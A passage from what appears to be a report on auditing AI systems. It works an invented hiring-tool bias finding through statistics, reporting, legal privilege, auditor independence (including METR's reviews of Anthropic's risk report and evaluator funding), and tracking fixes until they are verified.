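This is below the benchmark of 0.80. With 400 men advancing, the tool would have needed to advance at least 320 women to meet the benchmark, and 400 to treat the two groups equally.

The auditor also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. A z-score divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the differences that chance alone would produce. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 680 out of 2,000, or 0.34. The calculation is then:

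z = (0.40 − 0.28) ÷ √[0.34 × 0.66 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 0.12 ÷ 0.0212 ≈ 5.7

Statisticians conventionally take a score above about 2 as a sign that chance is an unlikely explanation. A score of 5.7 means that chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than once in 50 million samples.

An auditor should report both measures because either can mislead by itself. If the tool had advanced four of ten men and three of ten women, the impact ratio would be 0.75, below the benchmark, but the z-score would be only about 0.5 and the gap could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 applicants of each sex and advancement rates of 40% and 39%, the z-score would be about 4.6, but the ratio would be 0.975 and few people would call the gap serious.

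The full finding might read as follows.

| Part | Entry in the internal report |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The company's hiring policy, which both sides accepted as the standard before testing: the tool must advance each sex at no less than 80% of the rate for the sex it advances most often. |
| Observation | The tool advanced 400 of 1,000 men (40%) and 280 of 1,000 women (28%). The gap is 12 percentage points, the impact ratio is 0.70 and the z-score is about 5.7. |
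| Evidence | Decision records for all 2,000 applicants, the version number of the tool, and the test code, all in the annexes. |
| Cause | Probably the weight that the tool gives to unbroken employment. Women in the sample had more career breaks, and the gap narrowed when the auditor held this input constant. |
| Consequence | At the men's rate, 120 more women would have reached a recruiter. The company may be losing good candidates and faces a risk of discrimination claims. |
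| Severity | High. The tool is in daily use, and no person reviews the applicants it rejects. |
| Recommendation | Establish whether unbroken employment predicts performance in these jobs, change how the tool uses it, and retest before closing the finding. |
| Management response | Management accepts the figures and the recommendation. It notes that the auditor has not compared men and women with the same qualifications, and will supply the data to do so. |
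| Owner | Head of recruitment technology. |
| Due date | 90 days after the final report. |

The finding shows that the tool failed the company's policy, but it doesn't establish that the company broke the law. Management's point about qualifications is fair, because the men in the sample might have been better suited to the jobs. That calls for further analysis, but it doesn't justify leaving out the finding. The auditor is also right to write "probably" under the cause, because one test that narrows the gap is good evidence, but other inputs could also be contributing to the gap.

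Without the criterion, the finding would be only that women advanced less often than men. Managers could reply that some difference is normal, and nothing in the report would show they were wrong.

### What goes in the annexes, and who gets them

The annexes should let someone else repeat the audit. Internal auditors call this material workpapers, and the Institute of Internal Auditors suggests that each one record the source of the data, the population and sample, the period covered, and who did and reviewed the work. For the hiring tool, the annexes would hold the 2,000 decision records, the code for the calculations, the model card and notes of interviews with the developers. They should also identify the exact version of the tool. Gomez and colleagues suggest using a cryptographic check to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the safety tests.

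Few people need all of this. The engineers who will repair the tool need the code and test results, but they can usually work with records from which the auditor has removed applicants' names. Interview notes need more protection, because an employee who criticised a manager may suffer if that manager reads them. The board needs the findings and overall conclusion but rarely the raw data, though it should be able to ask for them.

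The Institute of Internal Auditors allows several versions of a report for different audiences, and suggests including a distribution list. The list seems useful because it later shows who knew about a problem. At a frontier developer, some annexes may be too dangerous to send. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors examine the most sensitive material, such as model weights and detailed test logs, in a "clean room" with no outside network and no way to export data. The company could keep the annexes on this material there too, and give only their reference numbers in the report.

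### From draft to final report

The auditor should check the facts with the developers before circulating a draft. An older GAO protocol includes an exit conference, where officials confirm that the key facts are current, correct and complete, and GAO sends them the draft only afterwards. There, the hiring tool's developers might point out that some of the applicants had withdrawn, or that the records came from two versions of the tool. Either mistake would change the figures, so it is much better to discover it before the board sees them.

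Management then responds in writing. Under GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, auditors report what officials think of the findings, conclusions and recommendations, and any corrective action they plan. Auditors include written comments in full or in summary. If officials comment only orally, the auditor writes a summary and asks them to check it. Having the comments in writing prevents managers from later claiming to have rejected a finding they accepted, and the auditor from misrepresenting their objections.

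When the auditor and management still disagree, the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards require them to follow an established procedure for setting out their positions, and each may attach a formal statement to the report. The auditor must also acknowledge repairs that management has already started or completed. A company that has acted quickly deserves credit, but the original finding should stay in the report so that the board learns the fault existed.

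Managers have most reason to dispute the severity rating, because a lower one means less urgency and often less attention from the board. They may ask the auditor to change "high" to "medium", or to call a "failure" an "opportunity for improvement". Sometimes the manager is right and the auditor has overestimated the harm. The best safeguard is to define the ratings before the audit starts. In the hiring example, the auditor could then ask whether the tool was still in daily use and whether a person now reviewed its rejections. If neither fact had changed, the rating should stay at "high", with the manager's objection printed next to it.

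The final report should go to the board as well as the product team. The product team can repair the tool, but it has deadlines and may have designed the feature that caused the trouble. The board can delay a launch or pay for a repair that the team can't afford. An internal audit function already reports to the board, but the Institute of Internal Auditors requires it to communicate individual results only "as appropriate", so a board may see a periodic summary instead of each report. If the summary covers only high-rated findings, the directors may not learn of a problem whose rating was softened.

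Outside auditors need a contract that gives them a similar route to the board or one of its committees, as Transluce's does. Directors may still not read a long technical report, so the auditor should ask for time at a meeting to present the most serious findings.

### Fear of litigation

A well-written finding is also useful to anyone suing the company. The hiring report shows that managers knew about the gap, when they learned of it and what they promised to do. HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) warns employers that a bias audit can become a plaintiff's "Exhibit A", and advises them to have lawyers commission or direct any review of an AI tool. The aim is to bring the audit under attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep out of court confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The National Law Review carries similar advice, but adds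 that the company should prepare a separate summary for regulators that is not privileged.

This worked for Workday, a company that sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them, is suing it for discrimination. His side asked for the data, code and results of Workday's bias tests. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice rather than a business purpose, and that no regulator had received the data. The district judge upheld the order in June.

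Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends such cases, calls the ruling a roadmap but notes its limits. The ruling does not bind other courts. A company that tests routinely and involves its lawyers only after a complaint will probably not get the same protection, and laws that require regular audits make it easier to argue that the tests had a business purpose. Workday also avoided arguing in court that its tests had found no bias, which would have put its privilege over the data at risk. It had publicly mentioned that it tests for bias, but the judge did not consider this enough to lose the privilege. Publishing the results might be enough, which is a problem for a company that wants both a privileged internal report and a public one.

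Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts. PYMNTS reports that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits and, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring, workforce reports it had filed with the government. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the court reminded readers that even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence. In the invented example, applicants who obtained the decision records could calculate the ratio of 0.70 in a few minutes. Privilege would mainly hide the auditor's analysis of the cause, which the engineers need most.

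Cybersecurity shows how much damage this can do, because companies have hired investigators through lawyers for years. After the theft of data on 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, a court ordered the bank to share its investigators' report with the people suing it. Soon afterwards, another federal court ruled against a company in a similar dispute because the reports had been produced in the ordinary course of business, according to Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021). Lawyers responded by putting tighter limits on written reports and recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022).

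The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that lawyers interviewed for Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) admitted trying to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels. Lawfare's *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* describes investigators who had to present their results orally or in a few bare slides, and lawyers who told clients not to show reports to their own IT staff in case a court decided that the reports served a business purpose.

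The same could easily happen with AI audits. A finding that has an owner and a due date and is copied to the engineering team looks much more like a business document than legal advice, so the features that make it useful also weaken the claim to privilege. Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance. This seems better for auditors too, provided the ordinary audit remains serious. The company's lawyers can study its legal exposure in private, while the auditor writes a full report that the engineers and the board can read. If the company puts everything through its lawyers, the head of recruitment technology may receive only an instruction to change how the tool treats career breaks, with no figures to show whether the change has worked.

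## Proposing fixes while staying independent

The finding about the hiring tool ends with a recommendation, and the auditor who wrote it may also have to judge whether the repair works. Galdon Clavell treats this as normal for AI auditors and as a way they differ from financial auditors. It creates what accountants call a self-review threat, the danger that auditors will be lenient when checking their own advice or work. Even honest auditors can be lenient in this way, because people find it hard to spot the flaws in a plan they helped to make.

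### From reporting a gap to building the repair

An auditor can help with a fix to very different degrees. The table shows these for the hiring tool, which had an impact ratio of 0.70 when company policy required at least 0.80.

| What the auditor does | In the hiring example | Whose work the auditor would judge at the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the gap | "The impact ratio is 0.70." | The company's |
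| States the result required | "The ratio must be at least 0.80 among new applicants." | The company's |
| Offers options | Lists several ways to reduce the effect of career breaks | The company's |
| Recommends one | "Stop using unbroken employment as an input." | The company's, although a failure would reflect badly on the advice |
| Helps design it | Works out with the engineers how the new scoring should treat career breaks | Partly the auditor's own |
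| Builds it | Writes the new scoring code | The auditor's own |
| Verifies it | Tests the repaired tool | Depends on how far the auditor went before this |

Reporting the gap and stating the required result create almost no self-review threat, because the company makes every decision about the repair. Offering options or recommending one creates a slight threat, because an auditor who advised removing an input, for example, would want that advice to work. But the retest uses the agreed benchmark, which leaves little room for leniency.

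The threat to independence becomes serious when the auditor helps design the repair. The design involves many small choices, such as which past applicants to train the tool on, or how to treat someone who took parental leave twice. If the repair fails its retest, some of the auditor's own choices were probably wrong, and the auditor has to admit this to a client who relied on them. Even an honest auditor can miss failures, because people who design a repair tend to test for the ones they thought of while designing it.

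Even recommending a fix can put an auditor's independence at risk when the result can't be measured. If an auditor advises a developer to "strengthen oversight" of its models, and no test can show whether oversight has become stronger, the easiest thing to check is whether the developer followed the advice. The auditor then ends up rewarding the developer for agreeing.

### What other professions allow

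American financial auditors work under the best-known restrictions. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans a public company's auditor from selling the company eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and running the internal audit function. The regulator can add more. An auditor who did this work would later have to rely on much of it when checking the accounts.

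However, the same profession routinely gives advice. American auditors must report serious weaknesses they notice in financial controls to management and the board's audit committee in writing, and many also send a "management letter" suggesting improvements. International Standard on Auditing 265, which many other countries use, expressly allows auditors to suggest remedies when they report such weaknesses, and to state whether they have checked that management acted. The accountants' international code of ethics bans firms from providing major audit clients with services that might create a self-review threat, but it exempts recommendations on matters that arise during the audit, provided the firm doesn't take over management's responsibilities. American auditors can also accept a separate engagement to report whether a weakness they found earlier still exists.

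Galdon Clavell therefore overstates the contrast. Financial auditors do propose solutions and sometimes report on the results, although this is a by-product of their work, and the public mainly sees their opinion on the accounts.

Her contrast applies much better to certification bodies, which check whether a company's management system meets a published standard. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for these bodies, they may not offer consultancy on management systems. Their auditors may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions or suggest the cause of a failure. Someone who has advised a company on its management system must wait two years before auditing it. Under these rules, the hiring auditor would have to leave "cause" and "recommendation" out of the finding.

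The same restrictions already apply to AI auditors who certify a company's management of AI against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. These auditors are not allowed to do what Galdon Clavell says algorithmic auditors do. The restrictions seem to depend more on the type of engagement than on whether the auditor is examining an algorithm or a set of accounts.

Internal auditors have more freedom to propose fixes. The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards let them write recommendations, ask management for an action plan, or agree on actions with management. But the Institute presumes that auditors have lost their objectivity if they provide assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the internal audit function has advised on an activity it now has to audit, its head must confirm that the advice doesn't compromise the audit and must choose staff accordingly.

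American government auditors routinely recommend fixes. Under the Government Accountability Office's standards, they should do so in performance audits whenever their findings are significant to the audit's objectives, and giving advice during an audit is a routine part of the job. Auditors lose their independence if they make management's decisions, so when they provide a service separate from the audit, the audited body must appoint someone with enough skill, knowledge or experience to oversee it, judge the results and accept responsibility for them.

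Certification bodies don't allow their auditors to propose specific solutions. The other three professions allow recommendations but are wary of auditors who design or run what they will later examine. AI auditors outside certification can reasonably follow those three, particularly because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platform auditors to make recommendations in some cases.

### Three fixes for the hiring tool

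Suppose the auditor sees three ways to repair the hiring tool. The simplest is to stop using unbroken employment as an input until the company can show that it predicts performance in these jobs. The auditor can recommend this without designing anything, since it follows from the probable cause. The engineers would still decide how to remove the input and how to handle others that reveal the same information, such as each job's start and end dates.

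The company could instead leave the tool unchanged and have a recruiter look at rejected applicants who have had career breaks. The auditor can recommend this too, because it changes the process around the tool and leaves the details to the company. The report should mention that this review might take a lot of staff time, since the tool rejected 1,320 of the 2,000 applicants in the sample, and that recruiters might count career breaks against applicants as much as the tool does.

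The third fix is to keep the input but give it less weight. The auditor can advise the company to reconsider the weight, but shouldn't choose the new one. An auditor who did might try different weights on the 2,000 records until the tool advanced 320 women for every 400 men, a ratio of exactly 0.80. Even if 0.80 were also the true long-run ratio, a fresh sample would fall below the benchmark about half the time. The auditor would then have to decide whether the cause was a poor choice of weight or an unlucky sample, and would have an obvious reason to favor the second explanation, having chosen the weight.

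If the input does predict performance, choosing the weight also means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. The people who run the company should decide this, because they will have to defend the decision to rejected applicants and perhaps in court.

Stating only the required result would keep the auditor furthest from the design, but the company could then choose a poor or illegal fix. It could reach 0.80 by advancing 350 men instead of 400 and leaving the number of women at 280, which would meet its policy without helping any women. It could also close the gap completely by lowering the cut-off score for women, but American law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women on employment-related tests. An auditor who knows about these shortcuts should rule them out in the report, which already involves giving some advice about the repair.

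### Arguments for and against giving advice

Few people have the expertise to find faults in advanced AI systems, and those who do often know how to fix them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, mentions supplementing expertise as one benefit of outside assessment. If an auditor has seen a fix work at another company and can describe it without breaching confidentiality, keeping quiet would leave users exposed to the fault for longer. But scarcity also makes auditors hard to replace as checkers, and anyone who helps design a safeguard can no longer test it independently. This is a good reason for auditors to stay out of design, but not for them to withhold recommendations.

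The lack of settled standards is another reason for AI auditors to give advice. A certification auditor can decline to suggest solutions because the company can read the standard and work out what it has to do. AI auditors seldom have a standard that companies can use this way. Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to be able to define criteria themselves, instead of only validating the company's chosen approach, and to include recommendations in their reports. A critic could object that auditors would then be judging companies against criteria they wrote themselves. Agreeing on the criteria in advance, as in the hiring audit, reduces this problem, and letting other experts comment on them would reduce it further.

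Advocates of advice exaggerate when they argue that a finding without a proposed fix is useless, since the company's engineers usually understand the system better than a visiting auditor and may find a better fix. But the hiring example shows how easily a company that is given only a number to meet can meet it in a bad way. Smaller companies that bought their tool from a vendor may have no engineers who can work out a fix.

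The most common objection to auditors giving advice is capture, meaning that they gradually come to see things as the company does. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

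The objection is serious, but it is mostly about auditors' relationships. METR's staff would have the same friends if they only reported findings. Government auditors make recommendations constantly, and they can better resist capture because they don't need the audited agency to hire them again. Giving advice does make capture somewhat more likely, because it brings auditors into regular contact with the people making the fixes and gives them a stake in whether the fixes succeed.

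Advice can also blur responsibility. A company that follows an auditor's recommendation and still causes harm can blame the auditor, who then has a reason to play the harm down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate the company's models, states that evaluators do not reduce Anthropic's accountability and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". This is the right principle, but it would be more useful in a dispute if the company also recorded who decided how to handle each finding.

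The hardest objection to answer seems to be that companies can present advice as assurance. A developer hires experts to improve its tests, then tells customers that outsiders have evaluated the product. That may be true, but customers will probably assume that the experts reached an independent verdict. OpenAI describes its work with outsiders as taking three forms: independent evaluations of risky capabilities, reviews of its methods for assessing risk, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks and provide input to OpenAI's own assessment. All three are useful, but only an independent evaluation gives the public a separate measurement of the model. The simplest answer is for companies to describe each piece of work accurately and never call a consultancy project an audit. Readers still have to trust the company to do this, unless the auditor has the right to correct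 it publicly.

### METR's two reviews of one risk report

METR faced a version of this problem in the spring of 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable model it had built, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main evidence that the model couldn't do this was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

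In its original review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. METR relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field.

Some of the survey's problems were basic. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was nearly zero. Five employees at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. METR had no evidence that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but pointed out that following up only with those who gave worrying answers could bias the results. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up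 research while humans still set the direction.

According to METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. Anthropic planned two changes to its report in response. The report had stated that none of the five survey participants believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to make this clear. METR also expected Anthropic to describe the improvements as "modest", as the survey did.

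On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two reviews of the company's risk report, and METR later published both. The original review covers the report as it stood, and the updated one assumes that Anthropic will make the changes. METR dropped one significant and one minor issue from the updated version, leaving four significant and three minor ones. It no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still judged the evidence inadequate.

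Anthropic thus planned to correct the two problems that it could solve by editing the text. The remaining criticisms, which better wording would not have resolved, mostly concerned the survey itself or Anthropic's reasoning from it. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral questions and an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", as well as other evidence such as trends in algorithmic efficiency.

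A reviewer whose comments change the text is partly reviewing its own work. METR suggested more accurate wording for the survey result, so if Anthropic adopted it, METR would be approving a sentence it had largely written. This overlap matters little for a factual correction, which anyone with the survey data could check. It would matter more if Anthropic redesigned the survey as METR advised and METR then had to judge whether the new survey was good enough.

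Comments can also make the auditee look more careful than it was. For example, the main text of METR's updated review does not mention that Anthropic had miscounted a missing answer in its favour. METR avoided giving that impression by publishing both reviews, explaining the differences in an appendix, and recommending that readers refer to the original. METR (2026) had also published two versions of its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk that the same model might sabotage the company's work. Publishing both versions takes some extra writing, but it seems the best available way to let a company benefit from criticism without hiding what it got wrong.

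The arrangement had two weaknesses. METR based the updated review on changes it expected but had not yet seen in the published report, although it promised a further review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Anthropic could also veto publication, as it could with METR's later review of its August report, although it made no redactions. METR said it wanted the company to have only redaction rights in future.

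METR gave advice in the spring but still disagreed with Anthropic on one point in the autumn. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, this time from the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. One disagreement can't prove independence, but a reviewer that had become protective of the company could easily have let the point go.

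### Who pays for the evaluation

An auditor that never gives advice may still depend on the company it audits for money. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examined 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety, and traced every evaluation they cited to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per system card.

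The same few evaluators worked with several developers, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was more concentrated than chance would explain. The mapping includes only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so there could be more. It also counts evaluations without measuring their quality, although a careful outside study can be more useful than many quick internal tests.

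Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for outside evaluation, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. METR, by contrast, took no payment for its autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens (the units in which AI companies measure and charge for model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

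Unpaid evaluators still depend on the company for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial criterion by refusing fees, but it needs Anthropic's permission to examine unreleased models, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

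The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets a minimum standard for embedded evaluators. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them anything that depends on their findings. The ban on conditional payment is necessary but easy to meet, and a company that meets it can still respond to an unflattering report by hiring a different evaluator the next year. The letter therefore calls for funding that continues even after such a report.

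Its condition on other business would be harder for a large consultancy to meet. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, and this business would be hard to dismiss as insignificant. Apollo Research advertises a monitoring product called Watcher on the same page as its principles for embedded evaluation. Selling a monitor is fine, but Apollo shouldn't evaluate the monitoring of a company that uses Watcher.

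An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, so that evaluators don't depend on the company they are examining. A harsh report would then be less likely to lose an evaluator its next contract. The companies as a group would still provide the money, so the fund would need managers the companies could not dismiss. The article calls philanthropic funding unpredictable and insufficient, and donors may own shares in AI companies.

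### Safeguards

An organisation that both advises and checks can assign the two jobs to separate teams, so that nobody checks a repair they designed. But both teams share an employer, which would lose money or reputation if the advice turned out badly. Congress evidently thought this risk too great for financial auditors, because its ban covers the whole firm, not just the people who do the audit. Separate teams help even less in a small non-profit, where everyone may report to the same director.

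It is better to have a different auditor test a fix than the one that found the problem. Anthropic already works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and OpenAI works with four outside organisations, so one could recommend a fix and another could test it. The second auditor would need time and access to learn the system, which is hard to justify for minor findings. It makes sense to require a second auditor when a finding is rated high severity or when the original auditor helped design the fix.

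The retester should also be independent of the first auditor, which may be difficult in such a small field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping boards, staff and funders among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. METR could still check Transluce's advice fairly, but readers should know about the connection.

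Auditors should therefore disclose the advice they have given. A useful disclosure would list each recommendation, whether the company adopted it, and who tested the result. It should also cover personal conflicts of interest, where current practice has gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the Forum's AEF-1 standard. The standard's question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors, which misses a job that ended last month, a finished consulting contract, or an offer still under discussion.

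In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to AEF-1's disclosure question although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was literally correct, and METR seems to have disclosed the talks separately, but the question didn't require it to. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The Forum could easily fix this by adding a similar period and a question about job offers. Brundage and colleagues go further and want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would protect independence but make it harder to recruit people who know how frontier companies work, so a short period might be the better compromise until there are more auditors.

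Finally, management should be responsible for choosing the repair and should state its choice and reasons in writing. The finding's owner should understand the repair well enough to reject the auditor's advice. Otherwise the auditor is making the decision, even if a manager signs it. For the hiring tool, the head of recruitment technology could accept the recommendation to remove the input, or explain why the company would rather have recruiters review the rejections. If the engineers instead wanted the auditor's help choosing a new weight, the auditor could agree, but someone else would then have to do the retest.

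## Tracking fixes until they are verified

Retests can be forgotten, so auditors keep a register with one entry for each finding and update the entry until the auditee has dealt with the problem. They copy the owner, severity and due date from the internal report and add a status, such as "open" or "verified", so that the board can see how far the repair has progressed.

*A brief guide to follow up*, written for internal auditors by the accountancy body ACCA, quotes the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) rule on following up fixes. Auditors must ask management about progress, carry out follow-up assessments focused on the greatest risks, and record the status of each action in a tracking system. ACCA recommends agreeing the details with management beforehand, including who on the audit side may clear an action. Outside auditors need to put these arrangements in their contract, because otherwise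 their access will probably end when they deliver the report.

### The states of a finding

Organisations use different names, but six states cover nearly everything that can happen to a finding.

| State | Meaning | Who may set it | Evidence, using the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The auditor has reported a gap and management has no agreed plan | The auditor | The finding, with its impact ratio of 0.70 |
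| Planned | Management has chosen a fix, an owner and a date | The owner, after the auditor confirms that the plan addresses the finding | A written plan to stop using unbroken employment as an input |
| Implemented | The owner reports that the fix is in use | The owner | The change record and the version number of the repaired tool |
| Verified | The fix has passed its closure criterion | An auditor who did not design the fix | A retest on new applicants |
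| Risk accepted | Management has decided to live with some or all of the problem | A senior executive other than the owner, who must inform the board | Signed reasons and an expiry date |
| Reopened | A problem has returned after the finding was closed | The auditor | A failed retest, a complaint or an incident |

The difference between "implemented" and "verified" matters most. The hiring tool's owner can report within 90 days that the engineers have removed the input, but the auditor can't test the result until enough people have applied under the new version. The register therefore needs one date for the repair and another for the retest. With a single date, either the finding looks overdue even though the engineers have made the fix, or the auditor comes under pressure to close it before the retest.

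A finding may reasonably stay "open" for a while, since the Institute of Internal Auditors accepts that management may not have a complete plan when the audit ends. A partly repaired finding should stay at "planned", with a note of what remains. This would apply if the company removed the input for new vacancies but kept the old version running for vacancies it had already advertised.

### Overdue findings and accepted risks

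A due date means little if the owner can keep moving it. ACCA wants progress reports to include missed and revised dates, particularly those that management has revised repeatedly, so the register should keep the original date next to the current one. ACCA also recommends reporting statistics on the status of actions. These help a board spot trends, but a company that has closed 19 of its 20 findings can report a closure rate of 95% even if the open finding concerns the hiring tool. Separate figures for each severity rating would show whether the findings still open are serious.

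Each organisation has to decide when to escalate an overdue finding. A sensible rule would be to report a high-rated finding to the board or its audit committee as soon as it misses its deadline, and a lower-rated one after a second missed deadline. The auditor should report it directly, because the manager of the person responsible for the fix may be causing the delay. The auditor can also report directly to the board or committee if management refuses to provide the data for a retest. The Institute of Internal Auditors treats restricted access as a "scope limitation", which the head of internal audit must take to the board if management won't resolve it.

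Going to a regulator is a bigger step. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to describe their response to an audit in an audit implementation report. Elsewhere, an outside auditor who goes to a regulator unasked could breach the confidentiality agreement, so the contract should specify when this is allowed. The case for allowing it is strongest when the board has known about a high-rated finding for months and the system is still harming people.

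Management may also decide not to repair a fault. Under the IIA's *Standard 2600*, a 2017 rule since replaced by Standard 11.5, a head of internal audit who thinks management may have accepted too much risk must discuss it with senior management, and must tell the board if this doesn't settle the matter. Resolving the risk is not the auditor's job. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the rule covers only risks that may be unacceptable to the organisation, and much of the harm from an AI system falls on other people. The hiring company might rationally accept a small chance of a lawsuit, while the women it rejected would have no say. The entry should record who would bear the harm, and no executive should be able to "accept" a breach of the law.

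Acceptance also needs an expiry date, because the risk can grow. Gomez and colleagues give the example of cyberattacks carried out with Anthropic's model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing such attacks, but by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. A developer that had accepted a weakness in its misuse monitoring in August would have been relying on an outdated estimate of the risk by November.

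### Agreeing on what counts as fixed

A closure criterion is the test, agreed in advance, that a fix must pass before the auditor closes the finding. It should specify the measure, the threshold, the data source, the sample size, the number of attempts and who runs the test. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises auditors to document the criteria they agree with management, so that management can't misinterpret or challenge them later. Documenting the criteria is at least as important for retests, because by then the owner has already told the board that the fix is done.

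Some findings can't be measured as a ratio, such as the invented one by Gomez and colleagues about incomplete incident logs. "Retention policy updated" would be a poor criterion for closing that finding, since the company could meet it by editing a document. A better criterion would require investigators to reconstruct all of 20 conversations that the auditor picks from those flagged in the past 90 days.

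The retest also needs new data, because engineers who adjust a tool until it performs well on the auditor's original records may only have fitted it to those records. The auditor should therefore choose the new sample or set a rule for choosing it, such as the first 1,000 men and 1,000 women to apply after the repair. A general-purpose model needs new test questions for the same reason.

Limiting the number of attempts prevents a company from retesting until it passes by chance. Suppose the hiring tool's true ratio were 0.75, below the required 0.80. If each retest sampled 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and about 38% of the men advanced, the tool would still pass about one retest in six by chance. A company that could try five times and report only the best result would have a 58% chance of passing at least once. A fair criterion either allows one attempt for each version of the repair or counts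 all attempts together.

### The hiring tool's retest

Suppose that the company stopped using unbroken employment as an input. Of the next 1,000 men and 1,000 women to apply, the tool advanced 380 men (38%) and 330 women (33%). The impact ratio is 0.33 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.87, and the gap has fallen from 12 percentage points to 5. The overall rate is 710 out of 2,000, or 0.355, which gives a z-score of:

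z = (0.38 − 0.33) ÷ √[0.355 × 0.645 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 0.05 ÷ 0.0214 ≈ 2.3

If the tool treated the two groups equally, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 50 samples. So a real difference probably remains, even though the tool now meets the company's policy.

| Measure | First test | Retest | Possible closure criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.87 | At least 0.80 | Closes |
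| z-score | 5.7 | 2.3 | Below 2 | Stays open |
| 95% range for the ratio | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.98 | Entirely above 0.80 | Stays open |

The last row accounts for chance variation in the ratio. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(0.67/330 + 0.62/380), or about 0.061, and the 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of that logarithm. The retest result is therefore compatible with a true ratio slightly below 0.80. At the same rates, the auditor would need about 2,100 applicants of each sex for the whole range to lie above the benchmark.

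A company could meet a requirement for a z-score below 2 by testing fewer people. With 200 applicants of each sex and the same rates, the z-score would be about 1.0, and the finding would be closed even though the tool was no fairer. Anyone who uses this criterion also has to specify the sample size.

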